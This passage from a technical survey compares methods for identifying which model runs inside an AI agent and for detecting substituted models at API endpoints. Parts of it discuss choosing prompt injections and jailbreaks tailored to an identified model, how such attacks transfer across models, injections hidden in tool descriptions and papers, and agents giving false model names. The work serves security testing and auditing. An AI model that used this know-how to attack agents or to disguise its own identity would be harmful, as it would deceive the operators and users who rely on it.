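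Siposova recommends having the agent refuse to identify itself, as an example of a single change that greatly reduces recognition. But her restrictive configuration changed three things at once, so it is less clear which instruction was responsible. The rigid format or the forced tool calls might account for most of the effect.

LLMmap's accuracy on the bare model was 61.54%, well below the 81–91% that Pasquini and colleagues reported for the open-set version. The published figures came from simulated applications with hidden instructions, which should have made the task harder, although Siposova describes them as measurements on raw models. The choice of models may partly explain the gap. Nearly half were closely related versions of Llama, and the right model was among LLMmap's top three in 87.18% of the bare-model trials, so many of the errors were near misses.

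She attributes the German result to an embedding model trained on English, but the LLMmap paper describes a multilingual one. It seems more likely that the stored signatures came mainly from English answers. If so, a tester could improve the results by collecting new signatures in German.

### When the confidence scores stop working

A method that is often wrong can still be useful if the tester knows when to trust it. If LLMmap correctly identified only seven of 39 agents, but gave high confidence to those seven and low confidence to the rest, a tester could accept the seven and record the others as unknown. The reliability of the confidence scores therefore matters more than the fall in accuracy.

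LLMmap provides two numbers that can serve as confidence scores. One is the distance between the agent's signature and the closest stored signature, which should be small. The other is the gap between the closest match and the runner-up, which should be large. Siposova checked whether these numbers differed between right and wrong identifications.

For the bare model and the default agent, the gap tended to be larger for right answers than for wrong ones. In the default configuration, the median gap was 13.66 for right answers and 4.69 for wrong ones. She suggests that flagging any identification with a gap below 5 would catch most of the unreliable results.

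For the German and restrictive agents, neither number separated right answers from wrong ones. In the restrictive configuration, the median gap was 7.97 for the seven right answers and 10.75 for the 32 wrong ones. Right answers should have the larger gap, though this reversal may be due to chance. A tester who applied the rule about gaps below 5 would have accepted at least half of the wrong answers.

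Seven right answers are too few to rule out a weak signal, but a tester needs evidence that a confidence score works, and this experiment found none. The tester also can't see the agent's hidden instructions, so a score that is informative for one agent may be meaningless for the next, with no visible warning.

Siposova did not test the detector that Pasquini and colleagues built to flag models missing from the database. The models in her experiment were in the database, but the agent's instructions had changed their answers. The detector might flag some of these cases, although it was not designed for them.

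### Letting another agent ask the questions

A tester can have another agent interview the target and reason about which model it uses, instead of sending fixed questions. When Siposova tried this, the interviewing agent identified the exact model in three of 39 trials (7.69%) with the default configuration and one of 39 (2.56%) with the restrictive one. LLMmap had identified it in 20 and seven trials, respectively.

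The interviewing agent's errors were heavily biased toward Claude and GPT. It named one of the two in 85.9% of all trials, although only four of the 13 models belonged to those families. It named Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Mixtral twice in 78 trials. Siposova attributes this to the interviewer defaulting to the families that appeared most often in its training data. False self-reports from the targets may also have contributed, since models that misstate their maker tend to name the same few companies. LLMmap's errors, by contrast, were spread across its database.

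This was one interviewing agent with one strategy, and Siposova doesn't present it as the best available. Another design might do much better. A tester who uses such an agent should first try it on known models from several vendors, because an interviewer biased toward guessing Claude or GPT will look accurate whenever the target is one of them.

### What a tester can take from the experiment

Siposova lists several limits to her results. She tested only 13 of the roughly 52 models in the database, one restrictive prompt and one language other than English. Tools, memory, retrieval and framework were present together, so she can't say how much each contributed. All the models ran through one provider, whose default settings or filters may have affected the answers. The three bare-model trials for each model also amount to repetitions of the same test, because there is no application around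 the model.

The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for an agent running a model from late 2026. The problem with the confidence scores is more likely to persist, because it arises whenever an agent's answers differ too much from those used to build the database.

A tester can reduce this problem by collecting reference answers under conditions close to the target's. To test an email assistant that replies in German, the tester would run several candidate models behind a similar harness, with similar tools and German instructions, and store their signatures. Siposova proposes building references from agents, and reports that adding a model to LLMmap takes about 100 questions and no specialised hardware. The tester can then run new trials on these known models and check whether a large gap goes with a correct answer. If it doesn't, the tester should record the target's model as unknown,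 regardless of which candidate ranks first.

Each question should start a new conversation where possible. LLMmap assumes that one question doesn't affect the answer to the next, but a harness normally keeps earlier exchanges in the model's input. An agent that has just refused a harmful request may answer a harmless question about its training more guardedly.

These methods require an agent that answers questions from strangers. Many agents only fetch pages or call services for their own users, and the operators of those pages and services can observe only the agents' choices and actions.

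## Identifying an agent's model from its choices and actions

A weather service can't question the agents that request its forecasts, but it can see which option an agent picks from a list. A developer who runs a coding agent on their own computer can see which files it opens and whether it tests its changes. These choices and actions come from the model's decisions, so they may still help identify the model when a harness alters its wording.

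Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, point out that a harness both mixes tool output into the model's replies and influences the model's behaviour by selecting the context, the available tools and the error messages. But it also gives the model decisions that a chatbot never faces. Two coding agents can make the same correction to a function, one by reading the file and editing it once, the other by looking up where else the program uses the function and then running the tests. Telling the agents to reply in German would change how they report their work, but probably not much of how they do it.

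### Multiple-choice questions in place of a CAPTCHA

Yan and colleagues designed CAPTA for a service that agents use. When an agent requests a weather forecast, the service first returns a verification step, like the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to distinguish people from bots. The agent answers multiple-choice questions and then gets the forecast. The service receives only the chosen options, not the agent's instructions or its conversation with the user. In the paper, the service is the attacker and could use the result to tailor hostile content to the model. A tester who controls a page or service the agent visits can use the same method legitimately.

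The questions are about preferences because capable models tend to give the same correct answers to factual questions. Good questions have many reasonable answers, so a question about the colours of the rainbow, with seven choices, is better than one about traffic lights, with only three. Good questions also use neutral wording, because words such as "best" push every model toward the same choice.

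To find such questions, the researchers had two models write 275 candidates. Seven models then listed possible answers to each one, and the researchers scored the question by how little the lists overlapped:

diversity = 1 − (the share of the seven models that listed an option, averaged over all options)

The diversity score is 0 if all seven models list the same options and 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, if each option comes from only one model. The score helped predict how well a question would identify a model. After the researchers had improved the options, a single answer to one of the five highest-scoring questions identified the right model out of seven an average of 73.4% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the five lowest-scoring questions.

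Whether a question can distinguish models depends as much on the answer options as on the question itself. When Yan and colleagues asked four models to choose a shape for the player tokens in a board game, all four chose the meeple, a small human figure, in all 20 trials. With the meeple removed from the list, a single answer could distinguish all four models: GPT-5.6-Luna chose the knight 19 times, Claude-Sonnet-5 the thimble 20 times, Gemini-3.7-Flash the cone 19 times and Kimi-K2.6 the car 20 times.

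A list of 30 options has more than a billion subsets, so the researchers used a language model to search for good ones. It proposed removals for up to 12 rounds, working from a table of how often each of the seven models chose each option. The table used code numbers for the models and options, so the search had to rely on the pattern of choices. After each removal, CAPTA queried the seven models again and kept the change only if at least two of these measures improved:

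- Mutual information, which is how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about which model gave it.
- The expected accuracy from one answer, if the tester always names the model most likely to give that answer.
- The strength of each model's favourite choice, since a tester will see only a few answers and needs them to be typical.

Across the 30 questions the researchers kept, this search raised the average accuracy of a single answer from 47.2% to 67.2%.

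### From choices to a match

CAPTA asks each known model every question 50 times and counts its choices. It then estimates the probability that the model will choose a given option:

probability = (times the model chose the option + 1) ÷ (number of reference answers + number of options)

As an invented example, suppose two models each gave 50 reference answers to a question with five options, and model A chose "thimble" 48 times while model B chose it three times. Adding one to each option's count gives estimated probabilities of 49/55 for A and 4/55 for B. If an unknown agent chooses "thimble", that answer favours A over B by 49 to 4, or about 12 to 1.

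Adding one to each count, which statisticians call Laplace smoothing, prevents any probability from being zero. Without it, a single unusual answer could rule out the right model, however well the other answers matched. It also limits how much one answer can affect the result. With these numbers, even an option that A always chose and B never chose would favour A by only 51 to 1.

CAPTA combines several answers by adding the logarithms of their probabilities for each candidate, then names the candidate with the highest total. This gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities but avoids extremely small numbers. If a second answer favoured B by 3 to 1, A would still be ahead by about 4 to 1.

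The calculation assumes that, for a given model, one answer doesn't affect the next. That holds if each question starts a new session. If an agent answers ten questions in one session, its earlier choices may influence the later ones.

### CAPTA's results, with and without an agent

Yan and colleagues first tested 25 models from ten families without an agent around them. Average accuracy was 91.7% with five questions and 99.0% with ten. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. With ten questions, CAPTA misidentified Grok-4.5 as Grok-4.6 in 6.0% of trials, and it needed 21 questions to identify every model at least 99% of the time. The researchers developed the questions using only seven of the 25 models, but accuracy on the other 18 was still 98.8% with ten questions. A tester can therefore add a new model without writing new questions.

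These trials repeatedly split one collection of answers, all gathered under the same conditions, into reference and test answers. The narrow margin of error (98.9% to 99.2%) doesn't account for how new answers might differ.

The test on agents was more realistic. The researchers ran seven models in each of four agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), which gave 28 pairs, and had each pair request a weather report. None refused the questions. Average accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30 (three to each of ten questions). But CAPTA had to choose among only those seven models, which the researchers had also used to develop the questions.

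Accuracy was below average for some pairs of model and agent. With ten answers, CAPTA identified Claude-Sonnet-5 every time in Hermes but only 67.1% of the time in OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which Yan and colleagues suggest changed the model's choices. With 30 answers, accuracy for Claude-Sonnet-5 in OpenClaw rose to 96.5%.

The user's task can change a model's choices too. When asked to pick a museum exhibit, MiniMax-M3 most often chose the dinosaur in a neutral setting, but during a flight search it chose something related to space in nine of ten answers. Overall identification accuracy fell only from 99.8% in the neutral setting to 98.9% in the flight search, because answers to the other questions still distinguished the models.

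Collecting more answers from an agent doesn't help identify its model if the reference answers were collected in a different format. When the researchers sent ten questions in a single request but used references from questions asked one at a time, accuracy was 87.1%. Adding a second group of ten reduced it to 72.9%, and CAPTA missed one of the models in every trial. With references collected in the same format, accuracy with two groups was 99.7%. A tester who adds questions without checking the format could become more confident in a wrong answer.

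### When the model may not be on the list

All these figures assume that the agent's model is one of the candidates. To handle models outside that set (open-set identification), CAPTA rejects a match whose score falls below a threshold. The tester sets the threshold by choosing how many known models CAPTA may wrongly reject. Yan and colleagues tested this with all 30 questions. For the results below, they had references for 20 models and treated the other five as unknown.

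| Target rate for wrongly rejecting known models | Unknown models rejected | Known models correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

At the most lenient setting, 1%, CAPTA misidentifies about one in five unknown models as a known one. The 5% setting halves that error and the 10% setting nearly halves it again, but these settings also discard more correct identifications. A long list of candidates also makes unknown models harder to detect, probably because one of the candidates is more likely to resemble them. With references for only five models, CAPTA rejected 95.5% of unknown models even at the 1% setting. The researchers didn't run this test inside agents, where shifts in preference could make known models look unfamiliar.

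Preparing the questions and references cost an estimated $485, based on the highest prices among the tested models. Adding a model costs between $4.50 and $17, and an identification with 10 to 30 questions costs 5 to 14 cents, not counting the agent's own instructions and history. Collecting separate references for each harness, or for questions sent in groups, is therefore affordable.

### Coding tasks that reveal working habits

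A tester who runs the harness can observe much more than the agent's choices. Wang and colleagues developed LIDAR for a developer whose coding agent runs locally but calls a model hosted by a remote provider. The developer can record every message, tool call, test result and file change, but can't see which model the provider actually serves.

LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

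| Decision | Task | What changes in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The request also tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| Recovery from failure | Run the tests, then fix a function that checks for even numbers | The first test run fails with a temporary error that is safe to retry |
| Conflicting requirements | Convert usernames to lowercase without changing the tests | One of the existing tests requires the original capital letters |

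In the first version of the verification task, nobody tells the agent to check its work. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the edited file before finishing, and MiniMax M3 looked at where the program used the function and ran the tests. The second version changes a condition to show how the agent responds. Wang and colleagues keep both results because the difference between them would be the same for an agent that always runs the tests and one that never does.

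LIDAR treats the six runs as one sample and converts it into 272 numbers. 144 of them describe behaviour in a particular run, such as whether the agent tested its code after the final edit. The other 128 are averages and measures of variation across the six runs. LIDAR translates each harness's records into common actions such as "inspect" or "modify", so running a test counts as the same action whichever tool the agent used.

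The researchers collected 15 reference samples for each model in each harness. LIDAR measures how far a new sample lies from these references, giving less weight to differences that also occur between runs of the same model. For instance, if the number of times a model rereads files varies between runs, one extra reading is little evidence. LIDAR also accounts for features that tend to occur together. It then converts the distances into a score for each model and names the model with the highest score.

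Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In closed-set identification, LIDAR identified the correct model 91.39% of the time in OpenCode, 98.89% in OpenHands and 96.30% in mini-swe-agent. The mini-swe-agent result may be the best guide to how LIDAR would perform in other harnesses, because the researchers had chosen its features and settings using the other two. However, they still collected new references for mini-swe-agent.

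Identifying a model depends on many habits together. For correctly identified samples, the most informative group of features typically supplied 10–12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. The conflicting-requirements task contributed most, and removing it lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points in a comparison on OpenCode and OpenHands.

The results were weaker when some models were missing from the references. The researchers kept 16 models as known, used four others to train a detector for unknown models, and saved the last four for the test. These four came from families that the references already covered, which makes the test harder. In OpenCode, LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 75.83% of samples from known models but also accepted 15% of those from unknown ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 75.83% and the 85% of unknown samples it rejected,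 was 80.42%. Balanced accuracy in the other two harnesses was 79.58% and 80.32%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how likely a name that LIDAR accepts is to be right. If half of the agents under test ran unknown models, at most 83% of the accepted names would be right, based on the OpenCode figures. Wang and colleagues found that dividing their calibration data differently cut false acceptances to 2.5%, but LIDAR then correctly identified only 58.75% of known samples.

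Two related approaches also use tool calls. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a method that records the arguments of each call and any resulting error, but it always chooses from a list of known models, so it can't report that a model is unknown. AgentProv uses the distribution of tool calls to check a provider's claim about its model.

### Matching conversations

An agent's conversations with strangers can also reveal its model. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* reports the 98% accuracy for ordinary conversations mentioned earlier. The researchers had a "detective" model chat with agents about customer service, negotiation and similar subjects, then trained a classifier on the words, letter sequences, punctuation and length of the agents' replies.

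The 98% result applies to a choice among only six models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-8B. Most were small and none were recent. The researchers also generated about 1,000 labelled conversations for the classifier for each combination of model and hidden instructions. A tester could collect that many for a few candidate models, but not for every set of instructions developers might write.

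The researchers therefore trained a second system to compare two conversations and judge whether they came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. In the main test, every pair of conversations involved the same model, and the instructions were new to the system. The results are given as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the same agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair from different agents. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The system's AUC was 0.768 for one pair of conversations and 0.943 with 50 conversations per agent.

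A system with a high AUC can still make many errors at the threshold a tester chooses. With one pair of conversations, the system found only 36.7% of true matches at a threshold that wrongly matched 9.5% of different agents. With 50 conversations, it found 76.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 7.3% of different agents.

The system also worked on five airlines' public assistants. After the researchers removed the opening turn and details such as airline names and destinations, its AUC was 0.867 with one pair of conversations and 0.927 with 50. In a separate test, having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94.

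A tester can use this comparison to find out whether a supplier's agent has changed since the last test, without knowing which model it used before. But if the conversations don't match, the supplier may have changed either the model or its instructions.

### Identifying an attacker from its requests

Sometimes a defender can't choose the agent's task, read its replies or run its harness. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr et al., 2026) studies this situation with agents that attack computer systems. The defender sets up a decoy service and sees only the requests and commands that reach it.

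The decoys require an agent to give identifying information before it can get something the attacker wants. One decoy is a tool server that appears to hold credentials for a company's systems. To open a session, the agent has to state which model it uses. To get the credentials, which are fake, it has to write an entry for an operator's log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. This gives the defender a declared model name and a sample of the model's writing.

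Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models with seven kinds of attack task. Declared names alone identified the right model in 84–90% of runs, depending on the decoy. In Yan and colleagues' test, only 8% of the answers to "What model are you?" named the exact model, but those models had no harness around them. In a real agent, the harness's instructions or settings may include the model's name. This could explain the difference, though Pasquini and colleagues didn't test it.

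Agents also declared at least one false model name in 32% of runs, often that of a retired model such as GPT-4o. The decoys rejected names on a list of common false answers, and the researchers took the first valid name not on the list as the agent's model. This method was correct in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name declared.

Writing style alone was much less accurate. Comparing counts of short letter sequences in each agent's text with those in samples from known models identified the right model in 36–54% of runs on the two decoys that collected text. Using the declared name when it was valid, and writing style otherwise, gave an accuracy of 90–92%. Most of that accuracy came from the agents naming themselves.

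The combined method trusts any valid name, so an attacker who knows about it can exploit this by having the agent give a false one. In a separate test, the researchers told six models to do so. Accuracy from declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method's accuracy fell with it. Accuracy from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are higher than in the main test, perhaps because this test used fewer models and only one task, and the references covered every task and harness.

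The researchers then changed the rule to trust a declared name only if they had a reference for that model, which raised the combined accuracy to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models without a reference. An agent that falsely claimed to be one of the 15 known models would get past this rule.

### Identifying the harness

Shibboleth also identifies the harness, which matters to a tester because an agent's choices and actions depend on it. Model behaviour reveals little about the harness, so Pasquini and colleagues look for technical differences between harnesses. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and access keys before the model reads them, each in its own way. A decoy can display three fake credentials in different formats and record which one the agent tries to use and whether it arrives complete or shortened. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for 150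 seconds to measure how long the harness waits, and checks whether several tool calls arrive together or one at a time.

Before the test, the researchers wrote rules for interpreting these signs, based on the source code of about 20 harnesses. The rules identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the evidence ruled out all but one harness, and the remaining one was always correct. Most of the other correct answers relied on weaker signs that a model can also produce, such as making tool calls one at a time. Claude Code, one of the four, ran only with Claude-Opus-5, and that model ran in no other harness, so the test can't fully separate their effects.

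### Why the results differ so much

These figures look hard to square with LLMmap's weak results on Siposova's agents, but the tests differed in several ways at once.

| Method and setting | Candidate models | Source of the references | Evidence for each identification | Right model named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, Siposova's default agents | About 52 | Not the tested agents | 8 answers | 51.28% |
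| LLMmap, Siposova's restrictive agents | About 52 | Not the tested agents | 8 answers | 17.95% |
| LLMmap, coding agents, tested by Wang and colleagues | 24 | The same harness | 8 answers | 44.58–56.67% |
| LIDAR, coding agents | 24 | The same harness | 6 coding runs | 91.39–98.89% |
| CAPTA, four agents | 7 | A similar web request, shared by all four agents | 10 or 30 choices | 94.1% or 99.7% |
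| Conversation classifier | 6 | Similar conversations | A few turns | 98% |
| Shibboleth, writing style only | 15 | Other attacks on the same decoy | Text written during one attack | 36–54% |

The length of the candidate list explains part of the gap. A random guess is right about 14% of the time with seven candidates and 2% with 52. Closely related models are also harder to tell apart, and Siposova's models included six versions of Llama. CAPTA's results on agents and those of the conversation classifier are therefore the least informative about how well a tester would do if they had to consider every model on the market.

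References from the same harness help, but they don't fully explain LIDAR's advantage over LLMmap. Wang and colleagues collected new reference answers for LLMmap in each coding harness, and LLMmap still identified only about half of the models. LIDAR did far better with the same harnesses and 24 candidates. This is the best evidence that a coding agent's actions reveal more about its model than its answers do, although the researchers who ran the comparison also designed LIDAR.

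They also tried LLMmap's method of detecting unknown models, which Siposova had left out. Their version wrongly accepted 90–100% of samples from unknown models, compared with 12–15% for LIDAR. The comparison was somewhat uneven because only LIDAR's detector was trained on examples of unknown models. Even so, a tester shouldn't rely on LLMmap to detect when a coding agent's model is missing from its database.

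The age of the models seems to matter less for accuracy. LLMmap's results on ordinary agents were similar in Siposova's tests of old models and Wang and colleagues' tests of recent ones. Age may matter more for which questions still work. Pasquini and colleagues used a published prompt injection to request the model's name, but they got a true name in none of 30 runs, and every agent recognised the injection. The decoy that required a name to open a session got the right name in 14 of 15 runs. Three of LLMmap's eight questions contain an injection, so recent agents may resist those too.

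More evidence usually improves the result, as with CAPTA's 30 answers and the 50 conversations. LLMmap uses only eight answers and LIDAR only six runs, though each run contains a series of decisions. Ten preference questions cost a few cents, while LIDAR needs 90 coding runs to build the references for one model in one harness.

The last difference is whether the agent tries to hide its model, as Siposova's restrictive agents did. Shibboleth's test suggests that hiding the name alone doesn't remove a model's writing style. When Wang and colleagues told six models to hide or change their identity, LIDAR's accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent. Rewriting the agent's final reply didn't affect LIDAR. But Wang and colleagues didn't test a provider that makes one model imitate another, and Yan and colleagues didn't test CAPTA on agents that deliberately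 give misleading answers.

For a coding agent in a known harness, LIDAR currently has the strongest evidence. For an agent that only visits pages or calls services, CAPTA is the more practical choice. If the harness is unknown, a tester could first identify it with decoys like Shibboleth's and then use references collected in that harness. These steps were tested separately, so the accuracy of the whole procedure is unknown, and a tester who misidentified the harness would use the wrong references.

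## What knowing the model is worth to a tester

Identifying an agent's model helps a tester only if it changes what they do next. They might choose attacks that have worked on that model, decide which published test results apply to the agent, or notice that the supplier has changed the model since the last test. Papers on fingerprinting often give the choice of attacks as their motivation, but that use has the least direct evidence of the three.

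### Choosing attacks for the model

Pasquini and colleagues write in the LLMmap paper that tailored prompt injections succeed significantly more often when the attacker knows the model's version. If the model's weights are public, a tester can download it and use its internal calculations to optimise an injection. If the model is proprietary, the tester can develop attacks through the vendor's API, without using up the target's rate limit or alerting its operator. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a demonstration in which they identify an application's model and then optimise an injection for it.

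Such a demonstration shows that the two steps can be combined, but not how much identifying the model adds. Yan and colleagues mention model-specific injections as a motive for CAPTA but do not study exploitation, so its high identification accuracy does not show whether attacks would succeed. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identify the models behind browser agents from their clicks and timing, but they too discuss targeted attacks only as a consequence. No published experiment seems to have compared attacks chosen with knowledge of an agent's model to attacks chosen without it.

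The closest comparison uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimised jailbreaks on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned variants of each. Jailbreaks made on a variant's own source model worked significantly better than those made on unrelated models.

This supports the idea that the right model matters, at least for attacks optimised using a model's weights. But the targets were models answering harmful requests, not agents diverted by something they read. The measure of transfer also counts a jailbreak only if it works on both the source and the target, so a source model that is hard to jailbreak gets a low score even if its few successful jailbreaks transfer well.

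### How well injections transfer

Knowing the model helps a tester less if an injection that works on one model usually works on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested attacks from a public competition and found that how well they transfer depends on which model they had succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% worked on other vulnerable models.

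*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Injections that diverted GPT-5 from a task also diverted other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

A tester who can't identify the model could therefore start with injections that have worked on the most robust models. This might provide much of the expected benefit of fingerprinting.

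Some attacks depend heavily on the model. *QueryIPI* (2025) planted instructions in a tool's description and tested them on five simulated coding agents. In the simulated Copilot, the attack success rate fell from 85% to almost zero when the researchers switched the model. They attribute this to Copilot joining all tool descriptions into one unstructured line, which different models process differently. The attack succeeded 26% of the time on average across models, but 95% of the time in the Cline agent with GPT-5. A tester would have needed to know both the agent and the model to predict these results.

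The style of an injection also matters. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested instructions hidden in scientific papers to make AI reviewers score them higher. Blunt commands worked very well on a DeepSeek reviewer but raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points. A set that relied more on role-play raised GPT-5's scores by 1.04 points and transferred more widely. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), most attacks suited a particular model and a particular harmful action, but a significant minority worked on several models with minimal changes.

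These results come from models that were current in 2025. Attackers have had more practice since, so newer attacks may transfer differently. The company Gray Swan held rounds of its public competition on indirect prompt injection in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### An experiment that would settle it

To measure what identification adds, experimenters would need an agent whose model is hidden from the tester, and a library of injections with known success rates on many models. They would run several tests on the same agent, with the same injection tasks, success check and budget, say 400 runs each. Only the choice of injections would differ:

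- injections with the best record on the model that the fingerprint names
- injections with the best record on a wrong model
- injections picked from the library at random.

The comparison should include the wrong model's list because any list of proven attacks may beat a random selection. Identification has helped only if the right model's list does better than the wrong model's. The two models should be about equally robust, since attacks that work on robust models transfer better anyway. It would also be useful to test injections that worked on the most robust models in the library, to see whether the tester needs a fingerprint at all. Fingerprinting should count against the budget of the test that uses it.

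Errors in identification reduce the gain:

expected success = p × R + (1 − p) × W

Here p is the accuracy of the fingerprint, R is the success rate of attacks chosen for the right model, and W is the rate for attacks chosen for a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose R is 30% and W is 20%. The tester can then expect a success rate of about 25% if the fingerprint is right 51% of the time, as LLMmap is on Siposova's default agents, and about 29% if it is right 91% of the time, as LIDAR is in OpenCode. A wrong fingerprint may lower the success rate by less in practice, because fingerprints often confuse closely related models, which may share weaknesses.

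### Applying published results

Knowing the model also helps a tester exclude published attack success rates that were measured on other models. A rate measured on the same model still may not apply to the agent under test. The QueryIPI figures show how much an attack's success can vary with the agent around the model.

The name of a model family is even less reliable. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how 36 versions of open models choose between equivalent tools. The choices of one Qwen3 version, trained to reason at length, were about 14 times farther from those of the other four Qwen3 models than those four were from each other. LLMmap sometimes named the right family but the wrong version, which could lead a tester to results for a model that behaves quite differently.

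Brand names can mislead in the same way. The three Hermes models in the comparison share a fine-tuning recipe but have different base models, and each chose tools more like its own base model than like the other two. This result and Tan and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks carry over from source models suggest that a tester could look first for results on the base model. The tool comparison is only a hint, because a preference for one calendar tool over another is not a security weakness.

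Published results are still useful for deciding what to try first, but a success rate measured on another agent shouldn't replace a measurement on the agent being tested.

### Noticing that the model has changed

To detect a change, a tester need only compare the model's present behaviour with a trusted reference or with records from the last test.

Testers have good reason to check that an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model, is serving the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered versions of Llama. According to Wang and colleagues, 11 of them gave answers that differed from the reference model's. Wang and colleagues also cite a later survey of 24 endpoints, in which 45.8% failed an identity check and some providers had replaced the advertised model entirely, for example GPT-5 with the much smaller GLM-4-9B. That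 survey relied mainly on LLMmap, which may have misidentified some of the models that failed.

Each of AgentProv's 20 scenarios gives the model a neutral request and several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. The order of the tools changes at random, and their descriptions are similar in length and structure. The tester sends each scenario 50 times to the endpoint and 50 times to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then counts how often the endpoint and the copy chose each tool. Answers with no tool call, or a malformed one, count as separate options.

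To compare the counts, AgentProv uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, based on the averages of chosen features. Here each feature records whether an answer was a particular option in a particular scenario, so the averages are simply shares of the answers. The squared discrepancy is then

T = Σ (reference share − endpoint share)²

where the sum covers every option in every scenario. In an invented test with one scenario, suppose the reference chooses the first tool 80% of the time and the second 20%, while the endpoint chooses each half the time. T is then 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

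Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, AgentProv pools the answers to each scenario, divides them at random into two equal groups and recalculates T. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports a difference only if the original T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself. Two earlier methods that compare text, including the one Gao and colleagues had used, also distinguished every pair, but they raised more false alarms when the provider added a hidden system prompt (standing instructions to the model). Wang and colleagues ran five small models with three such prompts each, without changing the models. AgentProv wrongly reported a difference in one of the 15 tests (7%), compared with ten (67%) for Gao and colleagues' method and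 eight (53%) for the other. A system prompt consisting of one space made Gao and colleagues' method wrongly report a difference for three of the five models.

Some of the 11 Llama endpoints may therefore have served the expected model, but with a hidden prompt or other settings that changed the text. AgentProv has a similar limit because a long enough prompt can also change tool choices. The paper warns that a rejection doesn't prove the model was substituted.

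A full check takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. But the tester must be able to choose which tools the model is offered, so the check suits a developer who buys access to a model better than someone testing a supplier's finished agent. Comparing conversations over time, as described earlier, is more practical for a finished agent.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. AgentProv can miss this. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini into a service sold as GPT-4o, AgentProv stopped detecting the substitution once half the requests went to the genuine model. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it stopped detecting the substitution once 40% of requests went to the genuine model.

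Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this case at the company TokenRhythm Technologies. The tester sends 200 different prompts to the endpoint and uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each response is. For each response,

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

where the expected surprise and the standard deviation are what the claimed model's own probabilities imply. A response from a different model may contain words that the claimed model would rarely choose, which gives a high z.

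Honest providers' settings also affect these scores. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. These settings tend to shift the scores of all responses together, while occasional substitution gives only a few responses unusual scores. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the responses whose z is still above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the claimed model.

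Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 0.069. They had based the classification on the providers' descriptions and a short test of the endpoints' settings, so they couldn't be certain that all 26 were honest.

To measure detection, they replaced 10% of the claimed model's responses with responses from another model. API-TAIL's power, the probability that it detects the substitution, was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, and power was 0.42, 0.33 and 0. When Qwen3.6-27B ran on its developer's platform and gave long answers, power never exceeded 0.07, even when it supplied a quarter of the responses. This is an important gap because replacing a model with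 its previous release is an ordinary way to cut costs.

API-TAIL also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. It did so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude.

For a closed model, a tester could compare one-word answers instead. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for things like a random number or a favourite colour. The error rate was 7.3% at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common, and rose to 10.6% with about 120 requests. In 10 of 34 comparisons between providers of the same named model, the answers differed by more than the study's benchmark for different models. The method doesn't work on models that always reason before answering, including some of the leading ones.

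### How a fingerprint can mislead

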